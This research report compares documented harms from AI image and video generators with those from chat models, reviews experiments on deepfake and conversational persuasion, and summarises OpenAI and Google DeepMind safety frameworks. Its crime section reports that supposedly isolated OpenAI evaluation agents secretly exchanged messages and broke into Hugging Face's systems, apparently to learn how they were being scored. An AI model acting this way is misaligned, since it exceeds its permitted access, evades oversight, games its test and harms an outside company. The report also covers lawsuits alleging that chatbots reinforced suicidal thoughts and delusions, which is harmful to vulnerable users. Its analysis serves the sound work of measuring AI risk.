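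The estimate for children is less certain. The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and extrapolated to about 23,000. With so few cases, sampling error alone gives a 95% range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and mistakes in judging age would add to the uncertainty. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, overstates the finding by writing of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, because 23,000 is a central estimate and the CCDH's category is wider than the legal one.

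It is also unclear how many images lacked the subject's consent, because the CCDH's criteria, as Conger and colleagues describe them, cover what a picture shows and not whether the person in it agreed. Some users may have altered pictures of themselves, as Musk did, but many clearly altered pictures of other people. Conger and colleagues quote a woman who demanded that Grok delete a picture of her.

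None of the three estimates gives the number of people depicted, but figures from Mr. Deepfakes, a forum for fake sexual videos that has since closed, give some indication. At its peak in 2023, the forum hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people, or about 11 per person. The ratio on X may have been very different, because users there often targeted ordinary people. Even if each victim appeared in a hundred images, 1.8 million images would still mean 18,000 victims.

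The Grok episode belongs with the visual harms rather than the chat harms because the pictures caused the harm, but it is not evidence about video. It also shows that harm depends heavily on the product a model is part of. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told the New York Times that earlier "nudifying" tools never had Grok's distribution, ease of use or integration into a large platform. A model with the same abilities would have humiliated fewer people in public if its app had kept the results private.

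X also restricted the product in stages. On January 8 it limited image creation through the Grok account to paying users. The following week it said that nobody could use the account to put real people in revealing clothing. The account then left most requests for bikinis unanswered but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits, and the separate Grok app and website continued to make sexual content in private.

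*Grok created 3 million sexualised images in eleven days* (The Daily Aus) reports that Indonesia and Malaysia were the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom, the British regulator of online services, contacted X on January 5 and opened a formal investigation a week later. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) says the investigation covers whether X assessed the risks before changing its service, took steps to keep illegal content from British users, and removed such content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

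Ofcom was still working towards a decision in October, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). Vergnolle treated the European Commission's investigation as unfinished in early December, the week an EU ban on nudification tools took effect. The Commission had fined X €120 million in December 2025, before the surge, so that fine was not a finding about the images.

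### Losses from deepfake fraud

Investigators can document individual deepfake frauds well, but totals are much less reliable. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video conference in which the other participants were fakes of his colleagues. The role of video is clear here, but a single case can't establish how common such frauds are.

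Broader figures usually mix AI fraud with other kinds. In December 2026 the European Commission issued preliminary findings against Meta over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The ads reached millions of people, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Brussels charges Meta over scam ads on Facebook and Instagram*. Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* reports that a typical ad shows a celebrity in an AI-made video or image explaining how an investment made them rich. It also cites an estimate by Henna Virkkunen, a Commission vice-president, that Europeans lose more than €4 billion a year to online financial scams. That figure includes scams that use no AI or video.

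Meta rejected the findings and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements since the previous year, 92% before anyone reported them. This figure doesn't show how many used AI either. To estimate the losses due to video generation, an investigator would need to know which advertisements used it and how many victims would have paid anyway.

### Chat users in crisis

OpenAI estimates in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups may overlap.

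ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares amount to 1.2 million people with signs of suicidal planning and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI now cites 1.2 billion weekly users, which would raise the numbers to 1.8 million and 840,000 if the shares have not changed. OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in the method could alter the estimates considerably.

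ChatGPT did not necessarily harm these people. Many people think about suicide without ever using a chatbot. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention estimates that 3.7 million American adults planned a suicide attempt in 2023. A service this large will have such people among its users, and some may come to it for help.

OpenAI's figures therefore show how many people depend on the model to respond well at a dangerous moment. Counting the harm would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly and how often a bad response changed what the person did. Researchers could estimate how often it responded badly by reading conversations, which only OpenAI can do on a large scale. The effect on what people did is much harder to estimate, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done after a different answer.

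OpenAI's estimates have the advantage of measuring a share of all its active users, whereas the Grok studies examined only publicly visible pictures on X. But OpenAI chose the definitions and published the result itself, and outsiders can't repeat the measurement.

### Lawsuits over deaths

Families have brought a series of lawsuits against chatbot companies. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge allowed most of the case to proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, also a defendant, agreed to settle with her and several other families.

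The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversation. In its November reply, OpenAI denied that it caused his death. It argued that he broke its terms of use and that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Seven more suits were filed against OpenAI in California that month, four over suicides and three over delusions or other psychological harm. In December 2025, the estate of Suzanne Adams sued OpenAI and Microsoft. Her son had killed her and then himself, and the estate claims that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoid delusions.

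A complaint contains one side's allegations, and a settlement does not establish what caused the harm. Both sides' claims in the Raine case could also be true, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still make matters worse in other replies. The suits are still better evidence than most incident reports in one respect, because they can include complete chat logs. Readers can then see what the model wrote, so the dispute is about what effect it had.

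The number of lawsuits is a poor guide to the number of deaths in which a chatbot played a part. Before suing, a family has to find the conversations, see a connection and get a lawyer. Publicity about earlier suits also makes later ones more likely, so a rise in suits doesn't prove that the harm is increasing.

### Crime and the Hugging Face intrusion

Text from a chat model can also help someone commit a crime. In January 2025, Las Vegas police said that the man who blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel had asked ChatGPT for information about explosives. The explosion caused minor injuries to seven bystanders. OpenAI said that the information was already public and that ChatGPT had warned him against illegal activity. If so, the marginal risk from ChatGPT was small, even though he misused it.

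Agents have done more of the work themselves. Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes a criminal who used its programming agent, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services. Some of the ransom demands exceeded $500,000, but this figure doesn't show how much victims paid.

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack took place on July 11–13, according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about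 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents' main aim was to understand how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers.

This case differs from every case above because no criminal was using the agents. An image or video generator may produce something its user didn't want, but somebody still has to publish it or show it to a victim. The agents acted directly against an outside company, and their developer identified them only after the victim announced the attack. However, the intrusion happened during a test of hacking ability, so it is weak evidence about how often agents in ordinary use would attack anyone.

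### Can the counts be compared?

Comparing video with chat by counting each modality's entries in an incident database would reveal little about its share of victims, because a single entry can cover one person or many. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents, which draws on news coverage, counts about three million images as one incident under the title *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026). A news report of a single person's death could also count as one incident.

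Such entries also repeat the weaknesses of their sources. The OECD's summary, which is labelled "AI generated", calls all three million images non-consensual, although the CCDH had not established that. Anyone counting entries by modality would also have to decide where to put Grok, since it is a chatbot, its output was images, and the harm spread through a social network.

Differences in use are just as important. xAI has claimed that its users generated 1.245 billion videos in 30 days. This figure is better compared with the number of ChatGPT messages than with OpenAI's 1.2 billion weekly users, which is a count of people. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, counted 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. Over 30 days that would be about 77 billion, or roughly 60 ChatGPT messages for every Grok video.

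If both kinds of model caused the same number of serious injuries, video would be about 60 times as dangerous per output. This is only an illustration, because nobody has counted serious injuries from either in a comparable way, and the two usage figures come from different times. A single message is also much smaller than a finished video. A delusion may build up over thousands of messages, whereas one clip can humiliate someone. Harm per person per year would be a fairer measure, but xAI's figure doesn't include the number of people who made the videos.

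The records probably understate harm from chat more than harm from public images, because harm from chat is harder to detect. The Grok images were public, so outsiders could sample them, and a person who saw herself in one knew that somebody had wronged her. Nobody outside the company sees a private conversation unless the user or a relative shares it, and a user with a delusion may not think anything is wrong.

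Some visual material also goes uncounted, though. The counts on X left out what people made in the Grok app and on its website. Someone who keeps a fake sexual video on his own computer may never be discovered, and the person in it may never know. There is less evidence about video than the large totals suggest, because the Grok episode, the IWF's latest figures and many of the children's reports concern still images or don't distinguish them from video.

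Cause is usually much easier to establish for intimate deepfakes than for fraud or suicide. A model made the picture, and the picture injures the person depicted. Fraud cases are less certain because the criminal might have succeeded with a letter. Suicide cases are the least certain because the person may have had an illness, family difficulties and other sources of encouragement. The chat cases therefore need careful interpretation, but they should not be counted as zero. If a chatbot contributed to even a small fraction of the suicides among users covered by OpenAI's estimates, the number of deaths could be well above the number of lawsuits.

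### Victims, exposure and the worst case

Images and video together have more identifiable victims than chat. NCMEC's 275 children alone far outnumber the people named in the lawsuits described here, and Mr. Deepfakes adds another 3,800 people. But a death is much more severe than most of these injuries, so more victims doesn't automatically mean more harm. The evidence that video alone has more victims is weaker, because the clearest count, from Mr. Deepfakes, dates from 2023 and covers videos that weren't made with the text-to-video services developers now release.

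More people use chat models directly than video models, and many of them are vulnerable when they do. It is less certain that chat exposes more people if exposure includes everyone who sees the output. A few people can make fake videos that millions watch, as the scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram show, and there is no count of that audience to compare with ChatGPT's weekly users.

Language models have the larger worst case, mainly when they have tools and can act as agents. A fake video can ruin a life or cost a company millions, and a well-timed one might contribute to violence, but people have to believe it and act on it. Agents can attack many organisations at once without having to persuade anyone. The Hugging Face intrusion is evidence that they can act this way without authorisation, but it doesn't show how much damage they could do, since the known attack affected one company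 and ended within days.

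## Does a false video persuade more than text or conversation?

People are somewhat more likely to believe an event happened when they see it on video than when they read about it, but video changes their opinions only slightly more than text does. The largest shifts of opinion in recent experiments came from text conversations with chat models. Most of the evidence on video concerns genuine clips or older fakes, so it may understate the effect that videos from current generators can have.

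A false video can have three effects that are easy to confuse. If a fabricated clip shows a mayor taking a bribe, a viewer may believe that she took it, think less of her, or vote against her. One effect doesn't guarantee another. A loyal supporter may believe the clip and still like the mayor, and someone who turns against her may not vote. A viewer may also think less of her while doubting that the clip is real.

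### Genuine video against a transcript

*The (minimal) persuasive advantage of political video over text* (Wittenberg, Tappin and colleagues, 2021) reports two survey experiments, with 7,609 Americans in total, that measured belief and opinion separately. The first used 48 political advertisements and the second 24 widely viewed YouTube clips about COVID-19. For each message, participants were randomly assigned to watch the clip, read a transcript that also described the important images, or receive nothing. They then rated, on five-point scales, whether the events had really happened and whether they agreed with the message.

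The table gives the advantage of video over the transcript in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary.

| Advantage of video over transcript | Political advertisements | COVID-19 clips |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that the event happened | 0.26 SD | 0.28 SD |
| Agreement with the message | 0.08 SD | 0.11 SD |
| Willingness to share it | 0.08 SD | 0.08 SD |
| Interest in learning more | 0.01 SD | 0.01 SD |

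If answers follow a bell curve, an advantage of 0.26 SD puts the average viewer ahead of about 60% of readers, and an advantage of 0.08 SD ahead of about 53%, where 50% would mean no difference. Each of the 72 clips had a larger advantage in belief than any clip had in agreement.

Wittenberg and colleagues point out that a transcript is a dull way to present an argument, so a well-written article might have persuaded people as much as the video did. But their participants had to look at whatever they received. On social media, a video may attract people who would scroll past an article, which would give it more influence than the experiment shows.

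The small effect on opinion also depends on what the clips contained. In one, Senator Bernie Sanders calls for free public college. A viewer who becomes certain that he said this has learned almost nothing about whether college should be free. In the example of the mayor, by contrast, the event itself is the reason to change one's mind.

A false video shifts average opinion more than text by the additional share of people it convinces, multiplied by the average change of opinion in someone who becomes convinced. In the Sanders case that change is close to zero, so even perfectly convincing footage would add little. In the bribery case it might be 30 points on a 100-point scale. If the fake clip convinced 60% of viewers and an article convinced 50% of readers, the clip would lower the mayor's average rating by 3 points more. These numbers are invented, but they show why a small effect in advertisements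 doesn't rule out a larger one for fabricated evidence. Wittenberg and colleagues thought concern about the persuasive power of deepfakes might be premature, but they used only genuine footage and called for tests with fakes.

### Can people recognise a fabricated speech?

The earlier experiments with fakes gave mixed results. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024) summarise several of them in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*. In an experiment with three false news stories, people found the stories more credible as video than as text. In another, with six deepfakes of politicians, people were no better or worse at telling true from false in video than in text. People who watched deepfakes formed no more false memories than people who read the same false news. A deepfake of a Dutch politician was no more persuasive than its text alone.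 This last result comes closest to answering the question, but it concerns one clip of one politician, which viewers found less credible than the real video it was adapted from.

Groh and colleagues then ran five experiments with 2,215 participants, mostly using real and fabricated speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. In the first, 501 people judged 32 speeches, knowing that half were fake, so guessing would have given 50% accuracy. Each speech appeared at random as a transcript, an audio recording, a silent video or some combination. Participants judged 57% of the transcripts correctly, 64% of the silent videos, 81% of the audio recordings and 86% of the videos with sound. In the third experiment, with 1,006 people, accuracy on fabricated speeches was 27 percentage points higher for video with sound than for transcripts.

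The finding that video made people more suspicious of fakes is compatible with Wittenberg and colleagues' result if footage gives people more detail to judge by. That detail makes genuine footage more believable, as Groh and colleagues also found for real speeches, but in a fake it includes flaws such as odd mouth movements or an unnatural voice. Video therefore helps a deceiver only if the fake has few noticeable flaws.

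Two of the experiments suggest that people become more trusting as the flaws disappear. In the second, participants caught 83% of fakes of Biden and Trump when an actor imitated the voice, but only 72% when software cloned it. In the fourth, Groh and colleagues removed the visual flaws by using real footage, half of it with the original voice and half with an actor's. Participants attributed 55% of the voices to an actor when they had only the sound, but 45% when they also saw the footage. The real footage therefore made people trust the voices more, whether or not they were genuine.

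People are also much less suspicious when nobody asks them whether something is fake. In the fifth experiment, 200 people wrote down what came to mind after each item. They expressed suspicion in 32% of their responses to fake videos, 13% of those to fake recordings and 7% of those to fake transcripts. For genuine videos, recordings and transcripts, the figures were 6%, 9% and 5%. When asked directly, other participants had identified 72% of fake videos of this kind. Some people may have had doubts that they didn't write down.

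These experiments probably overstate how well people would recognise a fake of someone less famous. Most adults in the United States have heard Biden and Trump speak many times and know what they are likely to say. The fakes were also of an older type that changes the lips of a person facing the camera, whereas a current generator can create the whole scene.

### Clips from the newest generators

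In November 2025, Xue, Qian and colleagues showed 973 American adults 18 short, silent videos each, half filmed by people and half generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney (*Sure Enough to Share?*, 2026). The videos covered everyday health, environmental and entertainment topics. Participants correctly classified 62.5% of the videos as AI-generated or filmed by people.

Accuracy alone can hide a habit of calling everything real. Xue and colleagues therefore separated skill from habit with two standard measures. If H is the share of AI clips that a participant correctly calls AI, F is the share of human-made clips that she wrongly calls AI, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, then:

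- Sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), which is zero for someone who can't tell the two apart.
- The response criterion is c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)], which is above zero for someone who tends to answer "human-made".

The averages were d′ = 0.66 and c = 0.02, meaning that participants had some ability to tell AI clips from genuine ones and almost no bias toward either answer. These averages imply that participants mistook nearly 40% of the AI clips for genuine ones and a similar share of the genuine clips for AI.

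Much of the fall in accuracy from 86% in the first experiment by Groh and colleagues to 62.5% here may come from the missing sound rather than better generators, because participants in that earlier experiment scored only 64% on silent videos. The content also differed, and knowing a politician's voice or opinions doesn't help anyone judge a clip of a stranger cooking. Other evidence does suggest that new clips are hard to recognise. Xue and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were right about only 43% of text-to-video clips, so they took most of them for real.

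Xue and colleagues also asked how likely participants were to share each clip in a chat with family or friends. Average willingness was low, at 2.4 on a seven-point scale. People who were more certain of their judgements than their accuracy justified were more willing to share. This doesn't show that overconfidence causes sharing, since some people may be both more confident and more sociable.

The experiment shows that current clips often pass as real, but not that they change anyone's opinion. A viewer who mistakes an invented glacier for a real one may not change their beliefs about glaciers. Measuring persuasion would require showing people clips that make a false claim, then asking them about it.

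### Persuasion by conversation

Researchers have measured the persuasiveness of chat models more thoroughly. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people across four experiments. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Nobody learned whether the other party was human. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics.

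The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research, and earned bonuses for doing well. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion on the 100-point scale, and how much further the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
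|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters still lost to the AI after eight hours with a tool that let them practise against it and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They drew level only when Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI to human speed and limited its messages to human length. The number of claims it made per conversation then fell from about 37 to 12. Without those limits, the AI could say more because it wrote nearly 300 words in an instant.

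In conversation, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion, and persuaders who made more false claims were hardly more likely to be seen as liars. In this respect, lying may be safer for a deceiver in conversation than in video, because a poorly made video can look fake, while a false statistic looks the same as a true one.

The models in these three experiments followed instructions to supply information, the strategy that had worked best in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), which reported three experiments with 76,977 participants. Information is less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so measuring opinion change is a poor substitute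 for measuring action. How much people felt they had learned correlated strongly with opinion change (r = 0.85) but not with behaviour change (r = −0.16, indistinguishable from zero).

In their fourth experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues did measure an action. After talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with people who had chatted about a neutral topic, participants gave an average of 21 pence more after talking to the AI and 7 pence more after talking to a canvasser. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years. Participants gave real money, but donating part of a £1 bonus is very different from changing one's vote or emptying a savings account.

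Most of these effects faded. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human effect was too small to detect. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 after about four and a half months, the earlier conversation made no detectable difference to what they gave. A conversation shortly before a vote might therefore matter much more than one held the previous year.

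There is less evidence about whether video makes people act. *Comparing a Video and Text Version of a Web-Based Computer-Tailored Intervention*, a trial of advice on preventing obesity among Dutch adults, compared each version with a control group. The video group ate less and had a lower body mass index than the control group, while the text group differed only in eating less. This suggests an advantage for video but doesn't establish one, because two versions can have different results against a control group without differing reliably from each other. The advice was also true, and the participants had reason to want it.

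### How OpenAI rated voice and text

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) describes an early attempt by a laboratory to score two modalities on one scale. GPT-4o could hold spoken conversations as well as written ones. Some testers worried that false information would be more persuasive when the model spoke it, especially with emotion. OpenAI therefore tested how persuasive the model was in each modality and graded the results as low, medium, high or critical under its Preparedness Framework, which still tracked persuasion at the time.

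For text, OpenAI measured how much GPT-4o's articles and chatbot conversations changed people's opinions on topics such as abortion, the minimum wage and immigration, and compared the results with those of articles by professional writers. Overall, GPT-4o was not more persuasive than the writers, but it did better in three of twelve comparisons. OpenAI therefore judged that text "marginally" reached medium risk.

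For voice, OpenAI measured party preferences in a hypothetical election. More than 3,800 people took part, all from US states where the Senate race was not close. They listened to a recorded message or held a spoken conversation, either with GPT-4o or with a human. OpenAI published the effect sizes without saying which belonged to which group, but readers can match them using the ratios it gave.

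| Spoken persuasion | Effect at once | Effect a week later |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, recorded message | 6.08% | −0.72% |
| Human, recorded message | 7.82% | 1.19% |
| GPT-4o, conversation | 5.74% | 0.82% |
| Human, conversation | 8.85% | 1.78% |

GPT-4o's recorded messages had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of human conversations. OpenAI rated voice as low risk. The model's overall rating was medium only because of text persuasion, since it scored low in every other category.

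The two ratings can't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive aloud than in writing, even though they use the same words, because OpenAI didn't have the same people hear and read the same message. The tests also covered different subjects. One measured views on policy and the other measured support for parties, and a person may change her mind about the minimum wage more easily than about a party she has supported for years. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's text with the work of professional writers, and its voice with human speakers. It had fixed its thresholds in advance, which protected the ratings from later adjustment.

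The voice test allows a narrower comparison, between recorded messages and conversations, because it measured both on the same outcome. With GPT-4o, the recorded message had a slightly larger immediate effect, so being able to answer objections did not make the model more persuasive. But the recordings were open attempts to persuade, and they didn't pretend to show an event.

Chat models have since become much more persuasive relative to humans. In 2024, GPT-4o's text was roughly as persuasive as professional writing, and its voice was less persuasive than a human's. Hackenburg and colleagues later found that AI was more persuasive in text than every group of human persuaders they tested. One of their six models was ChatGPT-4o, so better models may not be the only reason. The test conditions may also have helped the AI, which had room to make more claims than humans who had to type their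 replies during the conversation.

These newer results provide little evidence about voice. *The Sound of Persuasion* describes phone conversations between AI agents and 4,300 people, in which whether the agent had a male or female voice made no overall difference to its persuasiveness. The experiment did not compare hearing an argument with reading it. OpenAI's low rating for voice applies to a model from 2024, so it is not good evidence about speech from current models.

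### Do labels and warnings help?

A label can only work if viewers notice and believe it. Even then, they may accept that the event never happened but keep the opinion they formed from the video. The partial evidence from the experiments is not encouraging.

In their fifth experiment, Groh and colleagues first showed some participants an obvious deepfake in which a man's face and glasses changed shape. This acted as a warning, and raised the rate of suspicion by 7.4 percentage points for fake items and 6.3 points for genuine ones. The increase for fake items could be due to chance, but the increase for genuine ones was very unlikely to be. The warning seems to have made people more suspicious in general, without making them much better at telling fakes from real speeches. Such a warning could even help a politician dismiss a genuine recording.

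Training may work better, but the evidence for it has a similar weakness. Groh and colleagues cite an experiment with 94 people in which media literacy training raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. Of the 29 videos, 25 were fake, so someone who called every video fake would have scored 86%. The training may have taught people to recognise deepfakes, or it may only have made them more likely to call any video fake.

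Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a written message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive. That result shouldn't be applied directly to fake video, because an argument can be just as good when a machine wrote it, giving readers little reason to discount it, while a clip of a bribe loses its value as evidence once the viewer accepts that a machine made it. A label on a fake video should therefore have a greater effect than a label on an AI-written argument, at least on belief. None of these experiments labelled a deceptive clip and then measured belief, opinion and action, so they don't measure how much influence a clip keeps after it is watermarked.

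### Why there is no single ranking

The effects of video and conversation on opinion can be compared very roughly. In the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues, watching a clip changed agreement by about 0.15 or 0.25 standard deviations compared with seeing nothing. In the first three experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI conversations moved opinion by about 13 points. If the standard deviation on their scale was 30 points, which is only an assumption, that is about 0.43 standard deviations, or two to three times the effect of the clips. PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions* reports a similar contrast. In the 2024 American election, a six-minute text conversation moved support for a candidate by nearly 4 points out of 100, considerably more than strategists usually see from video advertisements.

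Conversation was more persuasive in these comparisons, but they tested it against ordinary advertising, not false evidence. They also don't adjust for time. Fourteen minutes is a long time to hold someone's attention, and a short clip may well persuade more per minute.

A clip and a conversation also persuade in different ways. A fake clip supplies what looks like proof but, unlike a chat model, it can't respond if a viewer objects that the person shown was abroad that day. A chat model can persuade people to adopt a conspiracy theory without using any footage. It is less clear how much the ability to adapt matters. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims accounted for much of the AI's advantage, but they couldn't tell whether the quantity itself was persuasive or whether more claims made each listener more likely to hear one that suited them.

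A video can have a larger total effect than a chat model, even if it persuades each person less, when it reaches enough people. For example, a clip that moves a million viewers by 1 point each has a larger total effect than a chat model that moves 50,000 people by 13 points each. People can forward a clip within seconds, while each conversation needs a willing participant. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the number of people who see a message usually varies far more than how persuasive it is. Audience size hardly matters when the aim is to turn one official or defraud one pensioner, and a patient conversation may work better.

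A direct comparison would test one false claim, such as the mayor's bribe. Researchers would randomly assign participants to watch a fabricated clip from a current generator, read a written report, talk to a chat model that asserted the claim, or do none of these. Another group would talk to a chat model that could also show the clip, since a real deceiver could use both. Half of each group would see a label. The researchers would measure belief in the bribe, opinion of the mayor and a decision with real money, both immediately and some months later. They would also have to tell participants the truth. Doing so before the later measurement would make that measurement difficult, but waiting would leave people misled in the meantime. None of the experiments described above combines these elements. The existing evidence supports a modest advantage for video in making people believe that something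 happened and a larger one for conversation in changing what they think about a policy.

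## Do safety frameworks rate video models as less dangerous?

Safety frameworks do in effect rate video models as less dangerous than language models, but only for catastrophic harms. OpenAI reported no evidence that the first Sora posed a significant risk of cyberattack, weapons development or autonomous action, and Google found little evidence of similar risks from Veo 3. In September 2026, OpenAI placed a language model, GPT-6 Astra, at the highest cyber level in its framework. Neither company's framework compares video models with language models directly, so this ranking is inferred from separate assessments. Most of the recorded harm from video, such as fraud and sexual imagery, falls outside the frameworks.

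### How the frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks a capability if it meets five criteria:

- There is a plausible path from the capability to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the capability.
- The harm could reach the scale in the definition.
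- Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no advanced AI.
- People would feel the harm at once, or nothing feasible could remedy it.

In April 2025 OpenAI decided that three categories met these criteria. Each has a High and a Critical threshold. The "zero-day exploits" in the table are attacks through flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

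| Tracked category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat | It helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes one without human intervention when connected to equipment |
| Cybersecurity | It automates whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and use of important flaws | It develops zero-day exploits for many well-protected critical systems without human intervention, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack from a goal alone |
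| AI self-improvement | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant | It fully automates AI research, or speeds up progress fivefold for several months |

OpenAI may not release a model that reaches High until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs such safeguards during development, and the 2025 text requires it to halt development until it has specified them.

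OpenAI applies its pre-release testing process only to releases with a "plausible chance" of reaching a threshold whose risks it hasn't already addressed. If it sees no such chance for a video model, it doesn't have to run the tests. When the process applies, OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, so that refusals don't hide what the model can do. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper study, such as expert red teaming or laboratory trials, before it makes a recommendation to senior management.

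Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) works similarly. Its thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, describe the minimum capabilities a model would need to create a path to severe harm. They cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattack, harmful manipulation, and the automation of AI research. In April 2026 Google DeepMind added lower "tracked" levels for harm that is significant but not severe, so far only for CBRN weapons and for models that might escape human control.

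Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a critical level. If a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company can release it to the public only after an internal review finds the remaining risk acceptable, based on a structured argument called a safety case. If a model reaches none of the levels, the company deems its risk acceptable. Modality, size and benchmark scores are among the characteristics it considers when deciding whether a new version of a model needs a full reassessment.

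### Why video models tend to stay below the thresholds

Almost every threshold in these frameworks describes a model that supplies expert knowledge, writes working code or acts on computers. A video generator such as the first Sora does none of these well. To contribute to a cyberattack, for example, it would have to show legible, correct code on screen, and someone would then have to copy and run it. A chat model can supply the same code as text, and an agent can also run it.

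The main dangers of video are that it can mislead viewers or harm the person it depicts. Greater realism doesn't bring a video model closer to a biological or cyber threshold, so a company could release a series of increasingly convincing deepfake generators without approaching one.

Persuasion was the exception in OpenAI's first framework, published in 2023. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes that framework's Critical threshold for persuasion in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. A model would have reached it by creating "(potentially interactive) content" that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief that went against their interests. Because the content only had to be "potentially" interactive, a non-interactive video clip might have qualified.

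### The verdicts on Sora and Veo 3

When OpenAI judged the first Sora under that framework in December 2024, it wrote that it had no evidence of significant risk in cybersecurity, CBRN weapons or model autonomy. It explained that such risks come mainly from models that operate computers, work with scientific knowledge or make decisions on their own, and that all of this was "currently beyond Sora's scope as a video-generation tool". OpenAI based this argument on the kind of tool Sora was and gave no test results to support it. The argument is reasonable for a model that only makes silent clips, but the word "currently" limits it to Sora as it was then.

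OpenAI gave Sora no persuasion score, although four months earlier it had rated GPT-4o's text as medium risk for persuasion and its voice as low. The card therefore doesn't show whether OpenAI thought Sora was more or less persuasive than its chat model. OpenAI did write that Sora could pose a risk through impersonation, misinformation or social engineering (manipulating people into giving away money, information or access). In response, it tried to block the likenesses of well-known public figures and added metadata, watermarks and fingerprints to help people identify the clips, since a video may persuade less once viewers know that a machine made it.

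Google released Veo 3 in May 2025. Google DeepMind's list of versions shows that version 2.0 of its framework was in force at the time. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* summarises that version as addressing misuse and deceptive alignment, in which a model hides aims its developers didn't intend.

Google reported "little evidence" of risks from self-replication, tool use and cybersecurity, and "limited" capability in CBRN weapons and explosives. This wording suggests that testers found some evidence of risk or some capability in each area, rather than none, but Google didn't describe the tests or relate the results to any Critical Capability Level. Google also reported that Veo 3 could make deepfakes, though worse ones than dedicated deepfake tools make.

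OpenAI and Google reached similar conclusions about weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI based its conclusions mainly on what a video tool is for, while Google's appear to come from testing. That makes Google's somewhat stronger evidence, even though their wording is less reassuring.

### Why Sora 2 has no framework verdict

OpenAI's system card for Sora 2, dated September 30, 2025, has no section on the Preparedness Framework. This may be because OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework that April. Persuasion was the only category in which the first Sora had raised a concern, and OpenAI had already said the others were beyond a video tool's scope. With persuasion gone from the framework, OpenAI could reasonably conclude that Sora 2 had no plausible chance of reaching any threshold.

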